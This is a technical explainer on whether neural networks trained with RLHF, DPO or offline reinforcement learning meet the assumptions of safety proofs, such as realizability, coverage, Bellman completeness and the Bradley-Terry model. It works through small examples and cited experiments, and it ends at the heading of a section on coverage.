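# Regularity assumptions in safety proofs, and whether trained neural networks satisfy them

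## What a safety guarantee assumes and how an assumption can be checked

A safety guarantee for a trained AI system is a mathematical theorem. If the model, the data and the training objective have certain properties, then the trained system comes within a stated margin of the best available behaviour or stays within stated limits. Mathematicians call these properties regularity assumptions because most of them exclude irregular cases, such as an objective that changes abruptly or data that contains no examples of good behaviour. Such theorems exist for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and for the methods that train language models on human judgements of their answers. These systems are neural networks with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A theorem can be correct even when the networks people train lack the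 properties it requires.

Safety researchers want such theorems because tests cover only the situations that somebody tried. A system may pass every test and then face a task unlike any of them, and this problem grows as systems take on work that people cannot easily check. A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, whether or not anyone tested it, and it states those conditions explicitly, so critics can dispute each one. Apparent progress during training can also mislead. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the true quality of a language model's answers can fall while its score from a learned judge keeps rising. The theory is young, however, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, still lists "the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees" among the field's frontier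 challenges.

### Policies, values and gradients

Most theory of reinforcement learning starts from the Markov decision process. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition rule P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ below 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and load, the action might be a direction of travel, and the reward might be 1 for each delivery.

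A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its value from a state s is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the robot starts at s and follows π:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Discounting keeps this sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Since no single reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

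When the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, its value is a function of θ. The gradient of that function is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the value fastest. The policy gradient theorem gives a formula for it:

∇V = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s,a) ]

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The oldest algorithm built on this idea, REINFORCE, runs the policy, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action, and shifts the parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. It then repeats this with the new policy. The formula doesn't guarantee that these small steps end at the best policy, but many theorems give conditions under which they do.

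### From human comparisons to a policy

Nobody can write down a reward for a language model's answers, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates one from people's choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers to get the reference policy, π_ref. They then sample pairs of answers from it and ask people which answer in each pair is better.

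To turn choices into rewards, the method needs a model of how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer a to a prompt x has a true reward r(x,a), and that

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of either choice. If the rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 5, it has a 99.3% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference. Developers train a second network, the reward model r̂, to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula.

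In the last phase they train the language model to maximise

E[ r̂(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, the KL divergence multiplied by a weight β. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers y drawn from the new policy, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those people compared, and a policy that produces very different answers may get high scores for bad text.

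Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the expression above for a reward r has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) sums over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). In the Bradley-Terry formula only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt appears, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one:

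−E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) thus acts as an implicit reward. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that the closed form is exact only for a "tabular" policy class, one containing every possible assignment of probabilities to answers. A network with a limited number of parameters cannot produce all of these assignments.

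### A guarantee taken apart

Huang and colleagues proved a theorem that has most of the features of its kind. It concerns a variant of DPO that differs in one line: where DPO has log z, with z the ratio π/π_ref, the variant has z + log z. The authors treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action, after which the episode ends. Such a one-step problem is a contextual bandit. Put schematically, the conditions are these:

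- A1. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and a number R_max.
- A2. The set Π of policies that the network can represent contains the policy that is best under the training objective (realizability).
- A3. For every policy in Π, the implicit rewards of two answers to one prompt differ by at most a number V_max.
- A4. The data are n independent comparisons, on prompts from the distribution used to judge the policy, between answers sampled from π_ref, and π_ref gives every answer some probability.

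Then, with a suitable β and with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ c · V_max · e^(2R_max) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

J is the average true reward over prompts, so the left side is how far the trained policy falls short of a comparison policy π⋆. On the right, c is an unspecified constant and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. C is a coverage coefficient, the average of π⋆(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over the answers that π⋆ gives. If π⋆ always gives the same answer and the reference policy gives that answer one time in ten, C is 10.

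The probability 1 − δ is over the random collection of comparisons and does not measure how often the finished model misbehaves. The gap is an average, so on a reward scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.01 is compatible with total failure on one prompt in a hundred. The choice of β also depends on C, which involves a policy nobody has. A developer who sets β without knowing C gets a weaker bound, with C in place of √C. The theorem describes the policy that exactly optimises the training loss over Π. Applying it to a trained model requires the further assumption that training finds this policy, which appears in the definition of the algorithm instead of in the list of assumptions.

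Coverage could also have gone in the list of assumptions, where many papers put it. For example, *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes bounded rewards and then states coverage in two forms, a strict global one and a local one restricted to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The local constant never exceeds the global one, so the local condition is easier to meet. Whether a paper assumes C is finite or leaves C in the bound, the reader needs to know how large C is.

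Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so the gap cannot exceed R_max whatever happens in training. The bound is therefore informative only if it is below R_max, which depends on the size of the constants. The table evaluates the formula with the illustrative values c = 1, V_max = 2R_max, C = 10, log(|Π|/δ) = 100 and a million comparisons.

| R_max | Preference rate at the widest reward difference | Bound on the gap | Comparisons needed to bring the bound down to a tenth of R_max |
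|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.47 | 22 million |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9 | 1.2 billion |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 7,000 | 190 trillion |

Only the first row beats the trivial bound, and large values of R_max are hard to avoid. If people prefer a coherent answer to gibberish 999 times in 1,000, the Bradley-Terry model puts the two rewards 6.9 apart, and e^(2R_max) is then about a million. The exponential factor arises because the sigmoid is flat at its ends. Reward differences of 5 and 6 produce preference rates of 99.3% and 99.8%, which take a great many comparisons to tell apart. Huang and colleagues regard the factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier analyses had it too. For example, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) has the factor (1 + e^R)² in a bound for a different algorithm. The policy count |Π| can make the bound even worse. A billion 16-bit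 parameters allow so many settings that log|Π| is about 11 billion rather than 100, although finer ways of counting effectively different policies can give a much smaller number.

So A1 can be true, with R_max = 7, and the guarantee can still be vacuous. A huge upper bound is not evidence that training goes badly, and the fault may lie with the algorithm or the proof rather than the problem. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, bound the number of steps that several algorithms need to come within ε of the best value, given exact gradients and one parameter for each state-action pair. For a simple form of gradient ascent, the bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ)⁶, which is 10¹² when γ = 0.99, multiplied by the numbers of states and actions and the square of a coverage coefficient. For the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step, the bound is 2/((1−γ)²ε). With the same γ and ε = 1 on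 a scale from 0 to 100, that is 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of states.

### Four ways to check a condition

The most satisfying check is a proof that every network of a given architecture has the property. Part of A4 can be proved this way. A language model computes probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each option and divides by the total, so every option has a probability above zero. However, sampling settings that discard unlikely words break this property, and a probability above zero may still be tiny, which makes C enormous. Developers can also build a condition in. Huang and colleagues observe that one can measure V_max and control it directly by clipping (cutting off values beyond a limit). An architecture can also rule a property out. Smoothness requires that the gradient change by at most L times the distance moved, for a fixed L. Tran, Zhang and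 Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, note that a common network component, the ReLU, has a kink at zero where no gradient exists, so a network built from it cannot be smooth everywhere. They add that one might hope such kinks make no practical difference.

A claim about all problems or all policy classes can be checked faster, because one counterexample refutes it. Agarwal and colleagues give a small decision process in which the value is not a concave function of the policy's parameters, so the standard theorems of convex optimisation do not apply to policy search in general. Gopalan and colleagues use three answers and a single parameter to show that DPO can go wrong when realizability fails. Such examples do not establish whether the networks people actually train resemble them, and a theorist can often respond with a narrower condition that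 excludes them.

Where neither proof nor counterexample decides, researchers can estimate the constant along a training run. For smoothness, Tran and colleagues take the parameters at successive steps, compute the gradient at both points on the same batch of data, and divide the change in the gradient by the distance between the points:

‖∇f(x_t) − ∇f(x_{t−1})‖ / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

If the objective is smooth with constant L, this ratio cannot exceed L. One step with a ratio of 500 therefore refutes the claim that L = 100.

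A run that never violates a global condition does not show that the condition holds. The condition covers all pairs of points in a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters, and a run visits very few of them. For example, the function f(x) = x⁴ has gradient 4x³. As long as a run stays between −1 and 1, the ratio of the change in gradient to the distance between points never passes 12. At x = 10 the gradient changes at a rate of 1,200, and farther out the rate grows without limit, so no constant L bounds the ratio everywhere. A record of the run would not show this. More runs help somewhat, but they start from similar points and follow similar algorithms, so they are far from a random sample of the space. A finite record also always has a finite maximum, so it can rule out particular values of L but never the claim that some L exists. Convexity has no free constant, so a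 single pair of points that violates its inequality refutes it.

Tran and colleagues argue for testing the quantity that the proof uses instead. Many convergence proofs bound the quantity of interest, such as the average excess loss, by an algebraic expression, and then bound that expression for the algorithm at hand. The global condition is often needed only for the first inequality, which one can test directly. For proofs based on convexity, the test divides the sum of ⟨∇F(x_t), x_t − x⋆⟩ over the run by the sum of F(x_t) − F(x⋆), where F is the loss and x⋆ a reference point. Convexity would make this ratio at least 1. If the ratio is only 0.1, the loss is not convex, but the proof still works with a bound ten times weaker. A negative ratio is more damaging than a violation of convexity alone, because no substitute assumption can make the proof apply to a run that violates an inequality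 the proof relies on.

This kind of measurement can certify a run only after the run is over, and it gives no assurance about the next one. It also requires substitutes for unknown quantities. Nobody knows the true optimum x⋆, so Tran and colleagues use the end point of an earlier run in its place. Conditions about human preferences are harder to measure. Realizability refers to the true reward, which people reveal only through noisy choices, and the coverage coefficient C refers to a policy that the developer is still trying to find. Any measurement of either has to use a substitute, such as a large reward model in place of the true reward, and the result is only as reliable as that substitute.

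## Realizability: whether the model can represent the right answer

Realizability, condition A2 in the theorem of Huang and colleagues, requires that the network be able to represent the best policy. Theorists make the same assumption about rewards and value functions. A class of reward models satisfies it if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward r⋆, up to a constant for each prompt. In tasks with many steps, a class of value functions satisfies it if it contains Q⋆, where Q⋆(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Otherwise, the class is misspecified, and even perfect training on unlimited data yields only an approximation.

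In preference training and value learning, an approximation can rank the options in the wrong order, and the trained policy then acts on that order. Approximations are often harmless in other settings. For example, a straight line fitted to a slightly curved relation stays close to the truth wherever there are data.

### Where DPO depends on realizability

The derivation of DPO solves the closed form of the optimal policy for the reward, then replaces the optimal policy with the network's policy π_θ. This replacement is valid only if the network can match the closed form for whatever reward people have, so the network must be able to adjust the probability of each response separately. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the policy class contains the closed-form solution for every reward function within given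 bounds. They call this assumption standard and write that "it is even needed for deriving the DPO loss".

No language model satisfies the realizability assumption if it is read literally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses to a single prompt, and a reward function can assign each of them any number. A network with a trillion parameters can represent only a trillion-dimensional surface in the resulting space of policies. If a policy class did contain all these policies, the logarithm of its size would be at least roughly the number of prompt-response pairs. The error bound that Viano and colleagues quote for DPO grows with the square root of that logarithm, so it would be too large to be useful.

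A2 is a milder assumption because it concerns only the true reward. People's preferences have structure, so a large network might capture them well, but nobody can check this because nobody has the true reward to compare against.

Gopalan and colleagues worked out what DPO does when the true reward lies outside the class. With unlimited comparisons it picks the θ that minimises

Σ n(a,b) · KL( true probability that people prefer a to b ‖ probability implied by π_θ ),

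where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(a,b) is the number of times the pair appears in the data. If the network can represent the true reward, some θ makes every term zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the terms compete, and the counts decide which of them the network fits well.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example that one can work by hand. There is one prompt with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best. The policy has a single parameter:

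π_θ = [ e^θ, e^(−θ), 1 ] / Z, with Z = e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1.

Training starts from θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 2. Raising θ moves probability from response 2 to response 1, and lowering it does the opposite. No value of θ makes responses 1 and 2 both more likely than response 3, although both have higher rewards.

The implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) of the three responses is βθ, −βθ and 0, plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. DPO tries to match these differences to the true ones:

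| Pair | True difference in reward | Implicit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 minus response 3 | 1 | βθ |
| Response 2 minus response 3 | 2 | −βθ |
| Response 2 minus response 1 | 1 | −2βθ |

Fitting the comparisons of 1 with 3 requires βθ = 1, but fitting either of the other pairs requires a negative θ. If nearly all the data compare 1 with 3, training settles close to βθ = 1, which makes response 1 the most likely and lowers the probability of the best response. The average reward is then 2 + (e^(−θ) − 1)/Z, which for every positive θ is below 2, its value before training.

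The published proof takes β to be large, which keeps the policy near its starting point. In this example, though, the implicit differences in the table are exact for any β, and β = 1 makes the effect easier to see:

| Training, with β = 1 | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 |
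| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward and the same one-parameter policy | 9%, 66%, 25% | 2.42 |
| Either method with an unrestricted policy | 24%, 67%, 9% | 2.58 |

This failure occurs even though the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, comparisons are unlimited, the algorithm minimises its loss exactly, and the reference policy has good coverage, giving every response a one-in-three chance. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way. Leaving the policy unchanged would keep the starting average reward, and the KL penalty is never negative, so any policy RLHF prefers must have at least as high an average reward.

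If the other two pairs appear equally often, DPO ends with a lower reward than it started with once comparisons of 1 with 3 make up more than about 65% of the data. Under condition A4, the pairs come from the reference policy, which here produces all three equally often. DPO then improves the policy, but by less than half as much as RLHF does. The drop in reward in this example therefore requires comparisons from some other source. Such comparisons are common, since many developers train on public datasets of answers that other models wrote.

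### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues base their proposed repair, AuxDPO, on the observation that when β is large, the policy RLHF finds depends on the reward only through the average of r(a) · ∇log π(a) under the reference policy. In the example this average is (r₁ − r₂)/3, so the rewards [2, 3, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5, 0] lead to the same policy, and DPO's one-parameter class can represent the second. The difference between the two rewards, [2.5, 2.5, 1], does not affect the policy, but DPO goes wrong because it tries to fit that part as well.

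AuxDPO adds a free number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset to absorb the remainder, and requires that the average of δ · ∇log π be zero. In the example, the model can then fit every comparison exactly with θ = −1/(2β), which is the RLHF solution for large β. The proportions of the pairs no longer matter as long as the data link every response to the others. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the exact version of AuxDPO comes arbitrarily close to the RLHF policy when β is large enough. For large networks, they replace the constraint with a penalty computed on each batch, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the algorithm they ran.

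The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. One condition trained the model on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of ranked answers. The other trained it on MMLU-Pro's own questions and held back a fifth of them for testing. IPO and DPOP in the table are two other variants of DPO.

| Method | Accuracy after general training | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
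|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

General training with DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects. In history, accuracy fell from 38.06% to 32.55%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.41%. But IPO did better than AuxDPO on a test of whether a one-billion-parameter Llama gave correct answers a higher score than incorrect ones. After general training, IPO improved accuracy by 14.58% and AuxDPO by 12.52%.

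AuxDPO also clearly outperformed DPO when the team trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it. This fits the theory, because a policy with fewer free parameters is more misspecified. But none of these tests measures how far the true reward is from what the network can represent. AuxDPO adds two free numbers for every comparison, which might also help in other ways, such as by absorbing mistaken labels.

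### When the reward model, the policy or both fall short

RLHF looks safer in the example partly because it is given the true reward. In practice, its reward model is also a network and may be misspecified. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods in all four cases. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

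| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | RLHF and DPO both find it | DPO finds it, RLHF can fall short |
| Policy class does not contain the best policy | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO can fall short | Either can win |

When only the reward model is too weak, RLHF loses information in its first stage and then optimises the wrong target, while DPO doesn't need a reward model. The three-response example belongs in the lower left cell. Fresh data do not always help there. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's own answers, does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed for it. When both classes are misspecified and the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, RLHF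 and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

It isn't obvious which cell describes a real system. Shi and colleagues note that reward models have sometimes been much smaller than policies, with 6 billion parameters against 175 billion in one well-known case from 2022, which suggests that the reward model is more likely to be misspecified. But they also argue that the policy has the harder function to learn. A reward model scores a finished answer, while an optimal policy must weight each token it writes by the exponentiated reward of all the ways the reference model might continue from there. For example, a grader can easily see whether a finished proof ends correctly, but an optimal policy must account for possible endings when it generates the first line. At equal size, the policy is therefore more likely to be misspecified.

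The harder function also takes more data to learn, even when both model classes can represent the right answer. In a two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward of the first token, Shi and colleagues show that the squared error of a reward model can shrink like k·log(d)/n with n comparisons, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. They cite measurements in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features carried the preference. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, k·log(d) is about 1,700, while d is 4,096. If the constants are similar, RLHF would need a little under half as many comparisons as DPO.

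Shi and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and used an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward, which let them control realizability directly. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was weak, and online DPO won when the reward model was weak. Online DPO also won when both were weak, which the team attributes to the reward model. The direction of each effect matches the theory, but the results come from three random seeds on a small model. The team also cites larger studies that show the same pattern, including one in which RLHF with a perfect reward signal beat DPO on Llama models.

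### Value functions learned from logged data

The analysis so far treats a whole answer as a single action. An agent that works through many steps usually needs a value function. When experiments are costly or dangerous, it has to learn this function from records of past behaviour, which theorists call offline reinforcement learning. Each record contains a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Realizability supports much weaker guarantees in this setting than in the single-action one.

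Most methods use the Bellman operator T, which turns any guess f about values into a new guess by looking one step ahead:

(Tf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of f(s′,a′) ].

The optimal value function Q⋆ is the only function that T leaves unchanged. The fitted Q-iteration algorithm starts from a function f₀ in its class F, computes Tf₀ from the logged data, takes the function in F nearest to the result as f₁, and repeats. Realizability means that Q⋆ is in F, but the targets Tf₀, Tf₁ and so on may not be.

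Suppose there is one state and one action, the reward is always 0, and γ = 0.9, so the true value is 0. Let F contain only the constant functions 0 and 1. Realizability holds because F contains the true value function. If the algorithm starts at 1, its target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The nearest function in F is 1, so the algorithm stays at 1 forever and returns the wrong answer, even with unlimited data covering every state and action.

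Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that Tf be in F for every f in F. The class {0} is complete, but adding the constant function 1 destroys completeness because T maps it to 0.9. Adding 0.9 then requires adding 0.81, then 0.729, and so on. The class of all constant functions with values from 0 to 1 is complete again. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that adding a single function can violate the condition. A standard measure of the violation is the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance from any Tf to the nearest function in F. It is 0 for {0}, 0.1 for {0, 1}, and 1 for {0, 1, 10}.

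In ordinary statistics, the remedy for misspecification is a richer function class and more data. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, points out that enlarging the class can make completeness harder to satisfy, because the larger class also has more Bellman updates to represent. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) makes the same point, calling the condition "non-monotone". A larger network therefore isn't guaranteed to come closer to satisfying the theorem's completeness assumption. A class rich enough to approximate every function would be nearly complete, but learning within it would take far more data.

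Another approach is to search F for a function that Tf leaves almost unchanged, without any iteration. This runs into a different problem. The logs contain samples of the next state and not its expectation, so the average of (f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,a′))² equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the sampled target. Minimising it therefore penalises a correct value function whenever the next state is unpredictable. Zanette describes the standard correction, which subtracts the smallest loss that any g in F achieves on the same targets. The variances cancel, and what remains is

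‖f − Tf‖² − min over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖².

The proofs need completeness to make the subtracted term zero. Without completeness, the correction can cancel out the error it should reveal. For example, in the class {0, 1}, the wrong function scores 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, the same as the right one.

Some recent guarantees hold even when these assumptions partly fail. Zanette proves error bounds for evaluating a fixed policy under realizability alone. In these bounds, the incompleteness of the class increases the amount of data needed but does not add an error that remains however much data is collected. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study value functions that are linear in known features, with logged data that need cover only the policy one wants to match. Their algorithm's loss grows with the square root of the inherent Bellman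 error, so an error of 0.0001 can produce a loss on the order of 0.01. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root.

### Realizability and good coverage together

In general, no algorithm can do without completeness, even when the data have good coverage. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster and colleagues proved it. They measure coverage by concentrability, a number C such that no policy makes any state and action more than C times as likely as the logged data do. When completeness also holds, the number of samples needed depends on C, the accuracy wanted, the discount factor and the logarithm of the size of F, but not on the number of states, which is very large in most problems of interest.

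The theorem describes a family of decision processes with at most S states and two actions. The class F contains only two functions, and it includes the value function of every policy, which is more than realizability requires. C is at most 16. Yet any algorithm given fewer than c·S^(1/3) samples falls short of the best policy by at least c′/(1−γ) on some member of the family, where c and c′ are fixed constants. No value exceeds 1/(1−γ), so this shortfall is a constant fraction of the full range. If a state consists of 100 yes-or-no features, S ≈ 10³⁰, and an algorithm needs at least about ten billion times c samples to choose reliably between the two candidate functions.

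The difficulty comes from logged states that no policy can reach in the environment at hand but that some policy could reach in another member of the family. These states create misleading correlations, and with few samples the learner cannot tell which environment it is in. Real logs contain only states that agents actually visited, so Foster and colleagues prove another bound for logs that real policies produced. The number of samples needed is then at least a constant times the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). This bound is weaker when coverage is good. The middle term is 4 at C = 64 and reaches a billion only at about C = 960.

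Both results concern the worst case. They rule out a general theorem that assumes only realizability and concentrability, but an actual robot or dialogue system may be much easier than the hardest member of the family. The barrier also depends on the learner being unable to interact with the environment. Foster and colleagues note that if the learner can run a simulator from the logged states, concentrability and a class that contains every policy's value function are enough.

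Researchers still try to avoid assuming completeness. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives calibration guarantees without this assumption. One of its two bounds for refining the estimates also avoids it, but the other relies on one-step updates and contains an inherent Bellman error term.

### Low Bellman error with wrong values

Developers can compute the Bellman error on their logs, but they cannot measure the distance to the true value function. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed that a low Bellman error does not mean the network has found the right answer. If Δ is the error in the estimated value, the Bellman error at a state and action equals Δ(s,a) − γ·E[Δ(s′,a′)], so errors in the same direction cancel. An estimate that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1 when γ = 0.99.

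When data are missing, a network can have zero Bellman error on the log and still be wrong about a state's value by any amount. Suppose all rewards in the environment are 0 and the log contains one transition, from state s₀ to state s₁. A network that assigns the value C to s₀ and C/γ to s₁ has zero Bellman error on the log, but the true value of s₀ is 0, so its estimate is wrong by C.

The team then looked for the effect in simulated robots. They took a fully trained policy and collected data with noisier and noisier versions of it. In the noisiest data, half the actions were uniformly random. They trained networks on this data to estimate the value of the original policy, and compared Bellman residual minimisation, which minimises the Bellman error directly, with fitted Q-evaluation, which works like fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error,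 and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Robot and data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisiest | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
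| Humanoid, noisiest | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest Humanoid data, the method with a Bellman error near zero was wrong by 63% of the average value, while the method with a Bellman error thousands of times larger was wrong by 10%. The networks were flexible enough to satisfy the Bellman equation on the data, but many wrong functions satisfied it too. Fitted Q-evaluation, whose standard analysis assumes completeness, did well. Nobody measured whether completeness held in these tasks, so this result doesn't show that the assumption was true or that the algorithm can do without it. These results date from 2022, and comparable measurements on the far larger networks of 2026 are hard to find.

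### Whether human choices fit the Bradley-Terry model

All the preference results above also assume that a true reward exists. Condition A1, the Bradley-Terry model, is a realizability assumption about people, because it requires some reward function to reproduce their choice probabilities. With three or more responses, this restricts what those probabilities can be. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both reward differences are about 1, so the model can hold only if they prefer A to C about 88% of the time.

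A mixed group of annotators can have preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, even if no annotator is unreasonable. Suppose half the annotators follow the model with rewards 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half choose at random. The group then prefers A to B, and B to C, 69% of the time each. From those two rates, the model predicts that the group will prefer A to C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

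Majority preferences can even form a cycle. If three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with three or more annotators and n responses, the probability of such a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for constants c₁ and c₂, which approaches 1 as n grows. One version of the proof assumes that each annotator picks a ranking uniformly at random, which is far from how people compare a good answer with gibberish. Another version allows some responses to be more popular than others. Even where the theorem applies, a cycle somewhere among a thousand responses may involve only mediocre ones of similar quality.

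A single person's preferences may also be inconsistent. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), human preferences show cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons, for instance accuracy in one pair and tone in the next. The survey gives no rate, and published measurements of how often this happens when people compare chatbot answers are hard to find. More evidence exists for language models as judges, which matters because datasets such as UltraFeedback take their ratings from a model. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested whether model judges on UltraFeedback prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, and varied the order of the answers to limit the effect of position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a mixture of competing rankings can produce cycles in models' choices, so the cycles need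 not be random noise around one ranking.

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) gives a formal test for whether a set of comparisons fits the model. With n items and k comparisons of each pair, the test can detect departures down to a size proportional to 1/√(nk), so a few comparisons per pair are enough when there are many items. The paper also shows that a small deviation, of order 1/√n, is enough to make the Bradley-Terry ranking disagree with the Borda ranking, which scores items by how they fare against all the others.

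The usual preference dataset is of little use for such a test because it contains only two responses for each prompt. Whatever fraction of people prefer one to the other, some difference in reward reproduces that fraction exactly. A developer would have to collect comparisons among three or more responses to the same prompt to discover a violation. The survey likewise reports a theorem that pairwise choices cannot reveal the different types of annotator who made them, and that revealing them requires rankings of at least three responses.

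If the model is wrong, the fitted reward depends on which pairs people compared. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) summarises consistency results showing that fitting recovers the true parameters when the data follow the model, but these results give no guarantee otherwise. In the circular-majority example, if nearly all the data compare A with B and B with C, the fitted rewards put A well above C and predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only 33% do. The same dependence on the mix of comparisons caused DPO's error in the three-response example, but here it affects RLHF as well, and a larger network does not help.

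Several alternatives drop the single reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes Nash learning, which treats alignment as a game between two policies, judged by whose answers people prefer. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on the General Preference Model, which represents each response as a vector and computes a score s(y,y′) for each pair, with s(y,y′) = −s(y′,y), so that it can represent cyclic preferences. These methods also need a different kind of guarantee, because the bound of Huang and colleagues limits a shortfall in true reward, and no true reward exists when preferences are cyclic. The guarantee has to be about how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's.

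## Coverage: whether the data or the base model reaches good behaviour

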